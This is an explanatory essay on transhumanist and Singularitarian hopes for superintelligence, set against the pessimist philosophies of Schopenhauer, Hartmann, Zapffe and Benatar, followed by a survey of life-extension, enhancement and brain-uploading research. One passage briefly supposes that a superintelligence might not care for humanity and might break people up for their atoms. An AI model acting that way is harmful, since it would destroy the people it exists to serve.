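# Transhumanist and Singularitarian hopes for superintelligence, philosophical pessimism, and the critics of both

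## What transhumanists, Singularitarians and pessimists each claim

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. Transhumanists want to end ageing and disease, raise intelligence and reduce suffering. Many look forward to posthumans, beings descended from or made by humans, with capacities far beyond those of anyone alive today. Singularitarians pin this hope on superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. They expect it to cause a break in history, which they call the Singularity, and they want to help make it a good one. Philosophical pessimists reject the hope that both groups share. They think life is bad on balance, or at least not worth starting, for reasons that progress cannot remove.

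### The transhumanists

Julian Huxley, a British evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, gave transhumanism its name, though writers on its history disagree about when. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) dates the name to 1927. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025), by the historian Ingrid Dunér, draws on Huxley's papers and dates it to February 1951, when he wrote a private note proposing "Transhumanism for the religion of the future". Huxley had come across the word "transhuman" in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*, and he liked the prefix because it suggested transformation. The 1927 date probably comes from confusing two books he published in 1957, one of which was a revision of a 1927 work.

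Most readers met the word in the other book, which opens with Huxley's short essay *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015). Huxley's central complaint was that the great majority of people who ever lived had suffered poverty, disease, overwork, cruelty or oppression, and that the hopes with which they consoled themselves had generally been unjustified. He called human life so far "a wretched makeshift, rooted in ignorance", but believed that knowledge could now lift the whole species out of it. His programme involved hardly any machinery. He asked for better education, towns that were not ugly, a check on population growth, and techniques of spiritual experience that people might learn as they learn tennis. The result would be "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Huxley was also a eugenicist, which Dunér mentions as one explanation for later transhumanists' silence about him, along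 with their habit of dismissing the recent past.

The next generation put technology at the centre. Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, proposed in the early 1960s that people freeze their dead until medicine could revive them. Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, a Belgian-born Iranian-American writer who later changed his name to FM-2030, taught at the New School for Social Research in New York. He thought the political left and right were equally out of date and called his own direction "up". He used "transhuman" to mean a transitional human, someone whose way of life formed a link to the posthuman era. His book *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) listed the signs: prostheses, plastic surgery, heavy use of telecommunications, constant travel, in vitro fertilisation and no religious belief. Bostrom, whose account is otherwise sympathetic, complains that nobody satisfactorily explained why having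 a nose job and flying often should bring a person closer to posthumanity.

The modern movement began with Max More, a British philosopher who moved to California and changed his surname from O'Connor to express his aim of constant improvement. In 1988 he and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy*, named as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute. Its conferences and email list brought together people who had previously pursued life extension, space colonies or cryonics (Ettinger's freezing of the dead) in separate groups. More's lexicon of Extropian terms (2001) dates "Extropian" to 1988 and "transhumanism", in his own sense, to 1990.

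That sense goes well beyond Huxley's. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More repeats his 1990 definition, in which transhumanists seek to use science and technology to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form and limitations. He argues that nobody owes allegiance to human nature, since it is only one point along an evolutionary path. Posthumans would no longer suffer from disease, ageing and inevitable death. They would think far better than people do and could choose to feel more joy and less anger, although More adds that they would probably face other challenges. He also maintains that he coined the word independently and that Huxley's use of it came to light years later. Dunér's evidence makes the gap between the two men look narrower, because an American book on cyborgs had recommended Huxley's idea of the transhuman to futurists in 1965, but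 it does not show that More had read the book or Huxley.

The early Extropians were libertarians, and some critics found them cultish. Bostrom, a philosopher later at Oxford, and David Pearce, a British utilitarian who wants to abolish all suffering, founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted to bring together transhumanists of all political views and develop a form of the doctrine that academics could respect. That April, when Bostrom announced the *Transhumanist Declaration* on a mailing list, he included the one-sentence summary he had been using in conversation, that people can and should use technology to overcome their biological limitations and transform the human condition. More than fifty people commented on drafts of the association's other founding document, a list of questions and answers. The list added that the technologies should be widely available,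 and some members later used this point to argue for a larger role for government than the Extropians would have accepted. The association is now called Humanity+.

In all these versions, transhumanism is a view about what is possible and desirable, not a prediction. More states explicitly that transhumanists need not believe that progress is inevitable or that the future will be free of dangers, and he acknowledges that one or two transhumanist writers have questioned even the movement's official optimism. A transhumanist can think that human beings ought to remake themselves and still doubt that they will succeed.

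### The Singularitarians

Singularitarians make a prediction and attach a duty to it. According to a glossary posted in December 2001 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist of artificial intelligence, Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who merely believes in the concept of a Singularity. Plus had also supplied the Extropians with several other new words. Yudkowsky wanted a movement. In a later account, reproduced on the AI safety research website the Alignment Forum, he says that Plus had not done much with the word, so he asked for ownership of it and Plus agreed. In April 1999 Yudkowsky announced a mailing list for Singularitarians, which people could join only with approval.

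Yudkowsky redefined the term in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). A Singularitarian was now someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and who works to that end. Belief alone was no longer enough; the key word, he wrote, was "act". He also set two further conditions. Singularitarians had to treat the Singularity as a natural event that people bring about with technology, and keep any religious prophecy separate from it. They also had to want it for everybody. Under this definition, someone who hopes to be the first to move their mind into a computer and leave the rest of humanity behind may be working towards a Singularity but is not a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky thought that even a person who expected superintelligence to exterminate humanity could qualify, if they expected to die with everyone else. Later writers, including the inventor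 Ray Kurzweil, have used the word without these conditions.

Yudkowsky hoped that every human being could grow endlessly in mind and in strength of personality. He pointed out that 150,000 people die every day, and he was working to permanently end evils including cruelty, despair, old age, pain, poverty, stupidity and torture. He called this a hope and refused to call it a promise, because superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up for their atoms, a possibility that later split the movement.

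### Three meanings of "Singularity"

Believers in a Singularity disagree about what it will be. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky identified three schools of thought and distinguished each school's modest core claim from its strong one.

Kurzweil is the leading advocate of *accelerating change*, the claim that technological advances speed up further advances, while people intuitively expect the next few decades to bring roughly as much change as the last few did. In its strong form, the claim is that technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given invention will arrive. The idea predates Kurzweil's work. Bostrom quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about ever faster progress, which appeared to be approaching "some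 essential singularity" in human history. In a 2001 essay, excerpted in Computerwoche's *QuickStudy*, Kurzweil defines the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

The *horizon* view comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from his magazine column of January 1983, which compared the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, beyond which humans could no longer understand the world. Vinge had met the problem in his own writing, where an intelligible story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back. The core claim is that minds better than human ones would make the future different in kind from anything that gadgets alone could bring. The strong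 claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all. Yudkowsky explains that you would have to play as well as a chess computer to know where it will move. Ten years after the column, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and asked whether anyone could guide events "so that we may survive".

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines that surpass people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could build even better ones. Yudkowsky, who counts himself in this school, takes its core claim to be that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In his strong claim, he compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows when each fission triggers,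 on average, more than one further fission. If each improvement in intelligence likewise triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the improvements multiply and lead to superintelligence before they meet any physical limit.

Yudkowsky's main point is that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. If Vinge's strong claim is right, the forecast is worthless, because it tries to predict what minds greater than the forecaster's will do. It also fails on the strong version of the explosion, because progress would then run at the speed of transistors and outpace the old trend. Evidence for one Singularity is therefore not automatically evidence for another, and a century of smooth growth would do little to show that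 an explosion is coming. The horizon is also a problem for people who hope superintelligence will reduce suffering, because they can't predict that it will if nobody can say anything about life after it arrives.

### Two kinds of pessimism

In ordinary speech, a pessimist expects events to go badly, which is forecast pessimism. Yudkowsky's *Principles* contain an example. In 2000 he was convinced that nanotechnology, by which he meant machinery that builds objects to exact molecular specifications, would inevitably lead to a very short global war, and he wanted to speed up the development of artificial intelligence so that it came first.

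Philosophical pessimism is a judgement about the value of life. Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher who is its best-known defender, held that life swings between the pain of wanting things and the boredom of having them, and that not existing would be preferable. He meant this verdict to apply in peace as well as in war, and even to people whose plans succeed, so it does not depend on predicting a catastrophe.

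A person can hold either kind of pessimism without the other. Yudkowsky expected a planetary war but also thought that life could be so good that it ought never to end, and the war was terrible to him largely because of what it would destroy. Eduard von Hartmann, a German philosopher of the generation after Schopenhauer, held the opposite combination. He believed that civilisation and knowledge would keep advancing, but he classed the expectation of future happiness among humanity's illusions. Someone today could forecast that superintelligence will arrive on schedule, harm nobody and cure every disease, and still maintain that it would have been better if no one had been born. A forecast, good or bad, is therefore not evidence for or against Schopenhauer's view. The two kinds of pessimism are easy to confuse in arguments about AI, where "pessimist" nearly always refers to a forecast.

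### Why the two outlooks are rivals

Transhumanists and philosophical pessimists describe human life in much the same way. Huxley's account of it as a wretched makeshift and Yudkowsky's catalogue of evils could appear in a pessimist's book with little change, and both sides mostly reject the consolation that suffering is natural or good for people. They disagree about what makes life bad. In *What Is Transhumanism?* (1998), Bostrom wrote that the new movement had given up the assumption that the human condition is "at root a constant". On the old view, politics can redistribute wealth and engineers can improve tools, but human nature stays as it is. Transhumanists think the worst features of life have causes in human biology and human ignorance, and that people can learn to change both.

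A philosophical pessimist thinks that at least one of those features is constant. It may be desire, which no satisfaction quiets for long, or the bare fact of having been brought into a life that can go badly. If the pessimist is right, better bodies and minds would not remove it. More's ideal is perpetual progress, in which posthumans keep overcoming limits and never reach a final state. He sees this as freedom, but a follower of Schopenhauer would see the same restlessness, prolonged.

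Each side therefore has a different question to answer. One is whether the remedy would work, meaning that a life without ageing, stupidity or involuntary pain would leave the pessimist nothing to object to. The other is whether the remedy will come, through a Singularity or more slowly. The arrival date hardly matters to the pessimist's case unless the remedy would work, in which case everything depends on whether anyone can build it.

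## The pessimist case against existence

Schopenhauer and the German philosophers who followed him used the word "pessimism" for several claims, and a person can hold some of them without the others. Hassan, in *The Varieties of Pessimism*, separates four:

- The historical thesis: history contains no significant progress.
- The modal thesis: this is the worst of all the worlds that could exist and persist.
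- The eudaemonic thesis: genuine happiness is impossible.
- The evaluative thesis: life is not worth living, and not existing would be preferable.

Schopenhauer held all four. His successors were choosier, and later in the nineteenth century "pessimism" usually meant the evaluative thesis.

Technology bears most directly on the historical thesis, which Hassan finds in three versions. Some writers thought that culture had fallen irrecoverably from a golden age, and others that further decline was inevitable, which is a kind of forecast pessimism. The third version is Schopenhauer's view that the human condition stays the same through every change in history. Better hospitals would not refute him, because only a technology that changed that condition could. In a passage that Ignacio Moya quotes in *The Philosopher*, the later German pessimist Olga Plümacher expected the future to heal many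 wounds and even to solve the "social question", but she thought that the great sources of suffering would remain because they come from the conditions of life.

Schopenhauer's claim that this is the worst of all possible worlds is the least important part of the pessimist case. He argued that slight changes in the atmosphere or the planets' orbits would wipe out life, so the world must already be as bad as it can be without collapsing. But a world with one more toothache would be worse and would not collapse. In *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), Hartmann instead agreed with Leibniz that this is the best of all possible worlds, but held that it is still worse than no world at all.

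Whether technology could make the eudaemonic thesis false depends on what prevents happiness. People could in principle remove an obstacle that comes from the way human bodies and brains now work, but if the obstacle is part of wanting anything at all, they could remove it only by ceasing to want. The Stoics, the Buddhists and Immanuel Kant all accepted some version of the thesis. Kant thought that a life measured by enjoyment alone would have a value below zero, but readers do not usually count him as a pessimist because he did not think enjoyment was the right measure.

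To get from "life contains more suffering than pleasure" to "life is not worth living", the pessimists had to assume that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself. Hartmann and Plümacher stated this openly, while Schopenhauer assumed it without saying so. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Hassan quotes, holds instead that experience itself has positive value, enough to make life worth living even when its bad contents outweigh its good ones. A pessimist can reply that the bad outweighs even this added value, but then has to show how bad life is.

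The evaluative thesis is therefore only as strong as the arguments for it, which depend on different kinds of premise. Some depend on facts about human beings as they now are, which technology could in principle change. Others depend on the structure of desire, which would cause trouble for any creature that wants things. An argument may also depend on a principle of value, which technology cannot change, though it might change which lives the principle condemns.

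### Schopenhauer on desire and boredom

Schopenhauer believed that everything in the world expresses a single blind striving, which he called the will. He thought the will was in conflict with itself throughout nature. One of his examples was the Australian bulldog ant: when it is cut in two, the head and tail fight each other until they die. His argument about happiness requires only the premise that living beings have needs and strive to meet them, so it doesn't depend on this metaphysics. Hassan reconstructs the rest of the argument in four steps.

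Happiness is the satisfaction of desire, but no satisfaction is final, because a creature that lives by striving soon wants something else. For every wish it fulfils, it leaves at least ten unfulfilled.

Striving is also painful. It starts from a felt lack, such as hunger, and obstacles then add frustration. The argument depends on the frustration as well as the lack, because an enjoyable pursuit might make up for a brief pang. Schopenhauer knew that people take pleasure in a long struggle towards a goal, but he argued that every pursuit contains some frustration, and that people pursue a great many things at once, some of which conflict.

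Schopenhauer argued that getting what one wants does not help for long, because a person with nothing left to strive for becomes bored. He thought this boredom could be severe, and said it drove convicts in solitary confinement in Philadelphia's prisons to suicide. He also thought it explained why the rich took to drink, opium and display, and why people with nothing to do picked quarrels.

The last step in Schopenhauer's argument is that the pleasure of satisfaction is only relief. People feel pain but not its absence, and they notice health, youth and freedom only after losing them. If he was right, pleasure can cancel pain but never exceed it, so even the best possible life contains no net pleasure. Miller explains in *Utopic Pessimism* (2015) that this reversed an old doctrine. Christian thinkers from Augustine to Leibniz had treated evil as the mere absence of good, so that God would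 not have created it, whereas Schopenhauer treated suffering as real and happiness as its absence.

Schopenhauer deliberately rested the argument on the structure of desire. He described hospitals, battlefields and slave quarters to make his conclusion vivid, but he refused to base the case on them. Readers could answer a list of miseries by saying that society may improve, or that the author is just gloomy. Bertrand Russell later treated both pessimism and optimism as matters of temperament. Moya objects that this confuses a mood with a system of claims about existence, and a philosopher's mood certainly can't make a premise true or false.

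Later pessimists found the best objection. Hartmann agreed that the removal of a pain is always a pleasure but denied that all pleasures are of this kind. People enjoy a pleasant taste, a piece of music or a scientific discovery without first suffering from its absence. Hassan adds the unexpected smell of cut grass on a summer walk. He points out that Schopenhauer, in his more careful moments, admitted such pleasures but replied that they are too rare, weak and short-lived to affect the balance. Schopenhauer suggested that anyone who doubted that pain outweighs pleasure compare the feelings of an animal eating another with those of the animal being eaten.

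This reply weakens his argument considerably, because if some pleasures are more than relief, the concept of desire alone doesn't prevent pleasure from outweighing pain. The number and strength of such pleasures depend on the particular creature. He can still claim, as a point about desire, that wanting never stops for long and that having nothing to want is unpleasant. Those claims rule out lasting contentment, but a life without it might still contain more pleasure than pain.

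Schopenhauer also had an argument that does not depend on weighing happiness against suffering. Hassan's *Individual vs. World in Schopenhauer's Pessimism* introduces it through an objection from the German sociologist Georg Simmel. In 1907 Simmel argued that we can judge whether one person has suffered too much for their happiness by comparing them with others, but we have nothing to compare the world's total happiness and suffering with. Schopenhauer seems to have foreseen this difficulty. He wrote that weighing was ultimately unnecessary, because the happiness of thousands could never undo the anguish of one individual, and present well-being could not undo a person's own past suffering. In his view, a world with a hundredth of the evil still ought not to exist.

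Hassan traces the claim that no good makes up for any evil to the idea that pleasure is only relief. But the claim can also stand alone as a principle of value, and then pleasures that relieve nothing, such as the smell of cut grass, don't count against it. The principle is more plausible when the good and the evil happen to different people than when both happen to the same person, because many people go through something painful to get something they want and are glad afterwards that they did.

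### Hartmann on the illusion of progress

Hartmann kept Schopenhauer's conclusion but argued for it from observation. In Hassan's account, he relied on four claims about how people feel. First, pain gets worse the longer it lasts, while pleasure grows stale. Second, desires for wealth, fame and power get stronger as people satisfy them. Third, pain affects people more than an equal amount of pleasure does. Hartmann reported that he would rather hear nothing than five minutes of discords followed by five minutes of fine music. Fourth, intelligence increases suffering, because cleverer people are more sensitive and see through more illusions.

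He sorted humanity's hopes of happiness into three stages of illusion and matched each to a period of history and a time of life. In the ancient world, as in childhood, people believed they could be happy in their present lives. In the Middle Ages, as in youth, they looked for happiness after death. Modern people, like adults in their prime, expect it in the world's future and work for descendants they believe will enjoy it.

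Hartmann took this modern hope seriously. He allowed that medicine might conquer infectious disease, that chemists might make food from inorganic matter and that states might solve their political problems. But he argued that these advances would only remove evils and would leave people wondering what to do with their easier lives. People would also get used to each improvement. Nobody who had grown up with railways, he thought, felt any happier for having them. As the outward causes of misery disappeared, people would find it harder to blame their circumstances and would begin to see that the trouble lay in willing itself.

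Hartmann thought history was heading towards this disillusionment, which would make a way out possible. He condemned individual suicide and asceticism as selfish and useless, since he believed that a single unconscious will underlies all individuals and carries on without them. Even if humanity died out by giving up sex, he thought, this will would take the next opportunity to produce human beings or something like them, and the misery would begin again.

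Hartmann argued that only a collective end to willing could work, and that it had three conditions. Most of the will active in the universe would have to be present in humanity. People would have to feel the folly of willing so deeply that a longing for peace governed their conduct. And they would need communications good enough to make a common decision at the same moment. He thought reason cannot suppress a desire directly but can arouse an opposite desire that cancels it. Humanity's joint will to stop willing would cancel the will that keeps the world in being, and the cosmos would disappear. Until then, he wanted people to throw themselves into life and hasten progress, because only progress could bring them to that point.

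This scheme depends entirely on Hartmann's metaphysics of a single will, which his four claims about feeling do not support, so a reader can accept the claims and reject the scheme. The claims describe present human beings. Hartmann extended them to the future by induction, so contrary facts can count against them.

The obvious evidence against pessimism is that most people surveyed in most countries rate their satisfaction with life above the middle of the scale. Hartmann expected such answers and distrusted them. He thought that the instinct of self-preservation biases people's judgment, that they forget unpleasant impressions and remember pleasant ones, and that hope makes the rest seem better than it is. Hassan compares this with the "Pollyanna Principle" of the psychologists Margaret Matlin and David Stang, who found that people tend to recall, predict and dwell on the pleasant more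 than the unpleasant.

But Hartmann also conceded that pleasure resting on an illusion is still pleasure and belongs in the total. If a woman enjoys her life partly because she wrongly thinks it is going well, the enjoyment is real. The bias is a reason to distrust her estimate of how much pleasure and pain she has had, but it does not show that the correct total is negative.

The English psychologist James Sully raised another objection in 1877. Even if pessimists proved that the world so far had contained far more misery than happiness, they would still have to show that people could not reduce or reverse that imbalance. Hartmann answers this with his account of the third illusion, but the account fits badly with his criticism of Schopenhauer. Because he had insisted that art and science give positive pleasure, he could not treat zero as the upper limit of happiness. He had to predict instead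 that these pleasures would fade, and he expected genius to die out and art to decay into a brief remedy for lethargy. This forecast about culture supports pessimism much less strongly than a necessary truth about desire would.

### Zapffe on too much consciousness

The Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe traced human suffering to evolution. In *The Last Messiah*, Zapffe (1933) starts from the premise that a species can overdevelop one ability until it becomes unfit to live, like a giant deer that supposedly died out because its antlers grew too heavy. He argues that human consciousness is a similar excess. Animals suffer only what happens to them, while humans also foresee death, feel compassion for the suffering of billions, and demand a justice that nature does not provide. Anyone who took all this in at once would be in constant panic.

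Most people are not, and Zapffe explains this with his other main premise, that they survive by artificially limiting what they are conscious of. He describes four ways of doing it:

- Isolation is keeping disturbing thoughts out of mind. Adults avoid talking to children about death, and some doctors see only the technical side of their work.
- Anchoring is fixing one's life to something that seems solid, such as a home, a church, the state or a career. A culture is a large system of shared anchorings, and people panic when one of the main ones gives way.
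- Distraction is filling the attention with a constant stream of impressions. Zapffe compares it to an aeroplane, which stays up only while it keeps moving.
- Sublimation, the rarest, is turning the pain of living into something valuable, as a writer of tragedies does. Zapffe offers his own essay as an example.

Ordinary mental health thus depends on suppressing the ability that makes human beings what they are. Zapffe did not expect progress to help. He thought that machines took over people's struggle with their surroundings, which left their minds with less to do and made them more dependent on distraction. Ambition would not help either, because people enjoy the rise and not the height they reach. Promotion from private to corporal may mean more to them than promotion from colonel to general. The essay ends with a prophet who tells humanity to "be infertile and let the earth be silent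 after ye", and the crowd promptly kills him.

The remark about promotion concerns the structure of desire and could have come from Schopenhauer. The rest of the argument depends on facts about human beings as they are now, who understand more than they can emotionally bear. It also depends on an unstated value judgement about how a person ought to feel. Any intelligent being could know that it will die and that the innocent suffer, but the argument treats despair as the honest response to this knowledge and calm as a kind of evasion.

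A critic can object that no evidence could count against the diagnosis. Both miserable and contented people confirm it, because contentment is taken as a sign of successful repression. A simpler explanation is that people become absorbed in families and work because they care about them. Zapffe would reply by pointing to what happens when the defences fail. He mentions prisoners who have lost most of their distractions, and German officers whose world collapsed after the First World War.

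These cases do not settle the matter, because prisoners have lost their freedom, and the officers had lost a war and their place in society. Such losses would hurt even if nobody had ever used a career or a country to avoid thinking about death. Better evidence would come from people who think hard about death and suffering while their lives are otherwise going well, and many of them seem to cope. Zapffe could reply that they are isolating or sublimating, but that reply assumes the theory it is meant to defend. His account is more convincing as a description of some people in some moods than as a claim about all humans.

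### Benatar on why it is better not to begin

Most recent defenders of antinatalism do not appeal to the will or any other hidden essence of the world. As Moya points out, procreation is also more central to their thinking than it was for the nineteenth-century pessimists. The South African philosopher David Benatar, the best known of these defenders, gives two independent arguments in his book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006).

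The better-known argument compares a life with the alternative in which that person never exists.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good, even though nobody enjoys the absence |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad, because nobody is deprived |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing when it comes to pain, and no worse when it comes to pleasure, because missing out on pleasure is bad only if there is somebody who misses out. He concludes that never existing has an advantage and no disadvantage, and that any life with some pain in it harms the person who lives it.

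He explains the point about pleasure with two imaginary people. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy lacks this ability but never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it.

Benatar supports the table with four judgements that he expects most people to share and that the asymmetry would explain. We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy. It is odd to have a child for the child's own benefit, but not odd to avoid having one because the child would suffer. Parents can regret, for a child's sake, having had a child who suffers, but nobody regrets, for a child's sake, not having conceived a happy one. And we feel sorry for people who suffer in distant places, but we do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

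The argument rests on a principle of value. Its only factual premise is that every life contains some pain, and a single pinprick would be enough. It applies to starting lives and does not imply that people already alive should end theirs, because they have an interest in continuing to live and death can deprive them of good things in the future.

Critics usually attack the claim that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit from it, since it is hard to see for whom it would be good. If it makes the world better without being good for anyone in particular, then by the same standard the absence of pleasure should make the world worse. If only what is good or bad for somebody counts, then absent pain is merely "not bad", just as absent pleasure is merely "not good". On either reading, the asymmetry between pain and pleasure disappears, and whether a life is worth starting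 depends on what it contains.

A related objection applies to the story of Sick and Healthy. Recovery is good only as a remedy for illness. If Schopenhauer were right that pleasure is only relief, pleasure would be good only as a remedy too. But a pleasure that doesn't relieve a prior lack is good in itself, and a life that contains it may have a real advantage over never existing.

Benatar replies that critics who reject the asymmetry must find another explanation for the judgements it supports. Some of these judgements are easy to explain. Duties not to harm may be stricter than duties to benefit, and a suffering child has a complaint against its parents that an unconceived child cannot have. The judgement about the empty island is harder to explain, since it involves nobody's duties. A critic may have to say that the island's emptiness is a small loss after all. Many people would find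 that easier to believe than that a long and happy life with one pinprick in it was a harm.

In the other argument, Benatar claims that human lives are much worse than people think. Like Hartmann, he appeals to the Pollyanna Principle. He adds that people stop counting bad conditions once they adapt to them, and that they overlook the troubles everyone shares because they judge their lives against other people's. He means both the hunger, tiredness, aches and frustrations of an ordinary day and the serious illness that many lives end in.

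This argument rests on facts about present human beings, and reported satisfaction counts against it as it does against Hartmann. Evidence that people overrate their lives shows that the reports are too high, but a life rated eight out of ten may still deserve a six. To show that such a life was not worth starting, Benatar needs a threshold for a life worth starting, and biases in memory and comparison cannot supply one. He can set the standard very high and ask how human lives would look to someone who was not used to them, but the dispute is then about values again.

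If life improved until only trivial pains were left, the claim that people overrate their lives would no longer be persuasive, but the asymmetry would still imply that those lives were not worth starting.

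## How technology is supposed to change the human body and mind

Many of the pessimists' premises describe a particular kind of body, one that ages, falls ill and has a brain with limited abilities. Transhumanists want to repair the damage of ageing, raise healthy people's abilities above the human norm (enhancement), and eventually move minds from brains to computers (uploading). Researchers have made real progress towards all three, but most of it either restores what patients have lost to illness or involves animals much smaller than humans.

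### Life extension

Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist, wanted doctors to repeatedly remove the damage that metabolism leaves in the body, which eventually makes people frail and kills them. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) sorts this damage into seven kinds, including lost cells, cells that have stopped dividing, mutations in mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) and waste that builds up inside and between cells. Other gerontologists hoped instead to slow the damage with drugs that mimic a low-calorie diet, and expected people to live perhaps 20 or 30 per cent longer.

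The repairs would not have to be complete. In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (2007), de Grey put total control over ageing centuries away, but thought it would be enough to give middle-aged people thirty more youthful years, which he expected within a few decades. Those patients would live to receive a better round of therapies, and then the one after that. The outcome depends on how fast the therapies improve. Take someone aged 60 who can expect 25 more years:

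| Remaining life added by each year of research | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | Death at 85 |
| 0.2 years | Death at 91 |
| 0.5 years | Death at 110 |
| 0.9 years | Death at 310 |
| 1 year | Always 25 years left |
| 1.2 years | 30 years left at 85, and 35 years left at 110 |

"Longevity escape velocity" is the point at which each year of research adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy. Slower progress only postpones death, but past this point people have more years ahead of them the older they get.

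De Grey also states the condition in terms of risk. At the ages when most people die, the chance of dying within the year rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If medicine cut the death rate at every age by 10 per cent a year, the two changes would nearly cancel. A 70-year-old with a 2 per cent risk would face a risk of over 13 per cent at 90 if medicine stood still, 9 per cent if death rates fell by 2 per cent a year, and 1.6 per cent if they fell by 10 per cent a year. At the 10 per cent pace, de Grey wrote, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The slightly older person would already be too frail when the therapies arrived.

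The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the improvements keep coming. Doctors cannot confirm that a treatment gives 60-year-olds twenty more years until many of those years have passed, and nobody has yet seen what goes wrong at the ages their patients would reach. A steady risk of death also would not make people immortal, since at 2 per cent a year half of any group would die within about 35 years.

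De Grey thought that with perhaps $100 million a year, researchers would probably achieve "robust mouse rejuvenation" within ten years. This meant tripling the remaining life of mice that had already lived two-thirds of their normal span, so that they lived two-thirds longer overall. He did not get that money, and the results published up to 2025 fall well short. Widjaja and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that blocking an inflammatory protein from middle age onwards lengthened mice's lives by more than 20 per cent. In 2025 Gkioni and colleagues achieved about 30 per cent by combining the drugs rapamycin and trametinib.

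The human trend is less encouraging. Olshansky and colleagues found in 2024 that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. This doesn't refute de Grey, who was writing about therapies that did not yet exist and allowed that they might take 25 to 100 years. But no human evidence so far suggests escape velocity is near.

### Genes, drugs and implants

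Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can already choose among embryos by their genes, but the expected gain in intelligence is small. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them slightly. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the embryo with the highest genetic score in a batch would be expected to have an IQ about 2.5 points above the average one. Better predictors would raise that figure, and gene editing could in principle go further. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editing therapy they had designed for his own rare mutation. Raising intelligence would be harder than correcting that single known fault, because it would require changing a great many variants without fully knowing what else they do.

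Drugs taken to improve thinking have so far had disappointing results. In 2023 Bowman and colleagues gave healthy volunteers hard puzzles to solve after taking stimulants that people use to study or work better, including methylphenidate and modafinil. The volunteers tried harder than on a placebo, but they used that effort less well and solved no more of the puzzles.

Brain-computer interfaces use electrodes to read neurons' activity and turn it into commands for a machine. Card and colleagues reported in 2024 that a man left barely able to speak by motor neurone disease could use an implant to produce sentences through a computer, with about 97 per cent of the words correct. People who can talk and type would gain much less from such a device, and surgery carries risks. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay on the prospects for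 copying brains, explains that implanted arrays usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time and that their threads damage tissue on the way in.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s microscopic robots will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect the neocortex, the outer layers that people use for language and abstract thought, to artificial neurons in the cloud. He thinks these extra layers would make new kinds of thought possible, as the growth of the neocortex did for our ancestors. Nobody has built such a robot, and today's implants are not early versions of one. If such robots worked, people would do more and more of their thinking in the cloud, and the merger would gradually become a form of uploading.

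### Uploading

To upload a mind, engineers would have to scan a brain, build a working model of it and run the model on a computer. The model would have to be an emulation rather than just a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation as one that also produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation would contain the memory or report that it was missing.

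Engineers would need a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of how its neurons behave, and software that combines the two. Researchers map the wiring by cutting a dead brain into extremely thin slices, photographing them with electron microscopes and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. AI now does much of the tracing. The cost has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the roundworm *C. elegans* in the 1980s to about $100 for small animals today. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map of the complete central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which Google and its partners published in September 2026. It includes more than 166,000 neurons, the most of any brain map so far, and 125 million connections. Asimov Press estimates that a first human map would cost around $100 billion. To lower that to $1 billion, researchers would have to map each neuron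 for a cent.

Recording brain activity is further behind. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded every signal from even 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, but the best recordings cover half of them, and only if the worm cannot move. Sampling every human neuron 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements a second, while the best imaging now manages about 20 million. For large brains, researchers will therefore have to work out how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do. People who hope to have their preserved brains uploaded also need this problem solved, because a dead brain has no activity to record.

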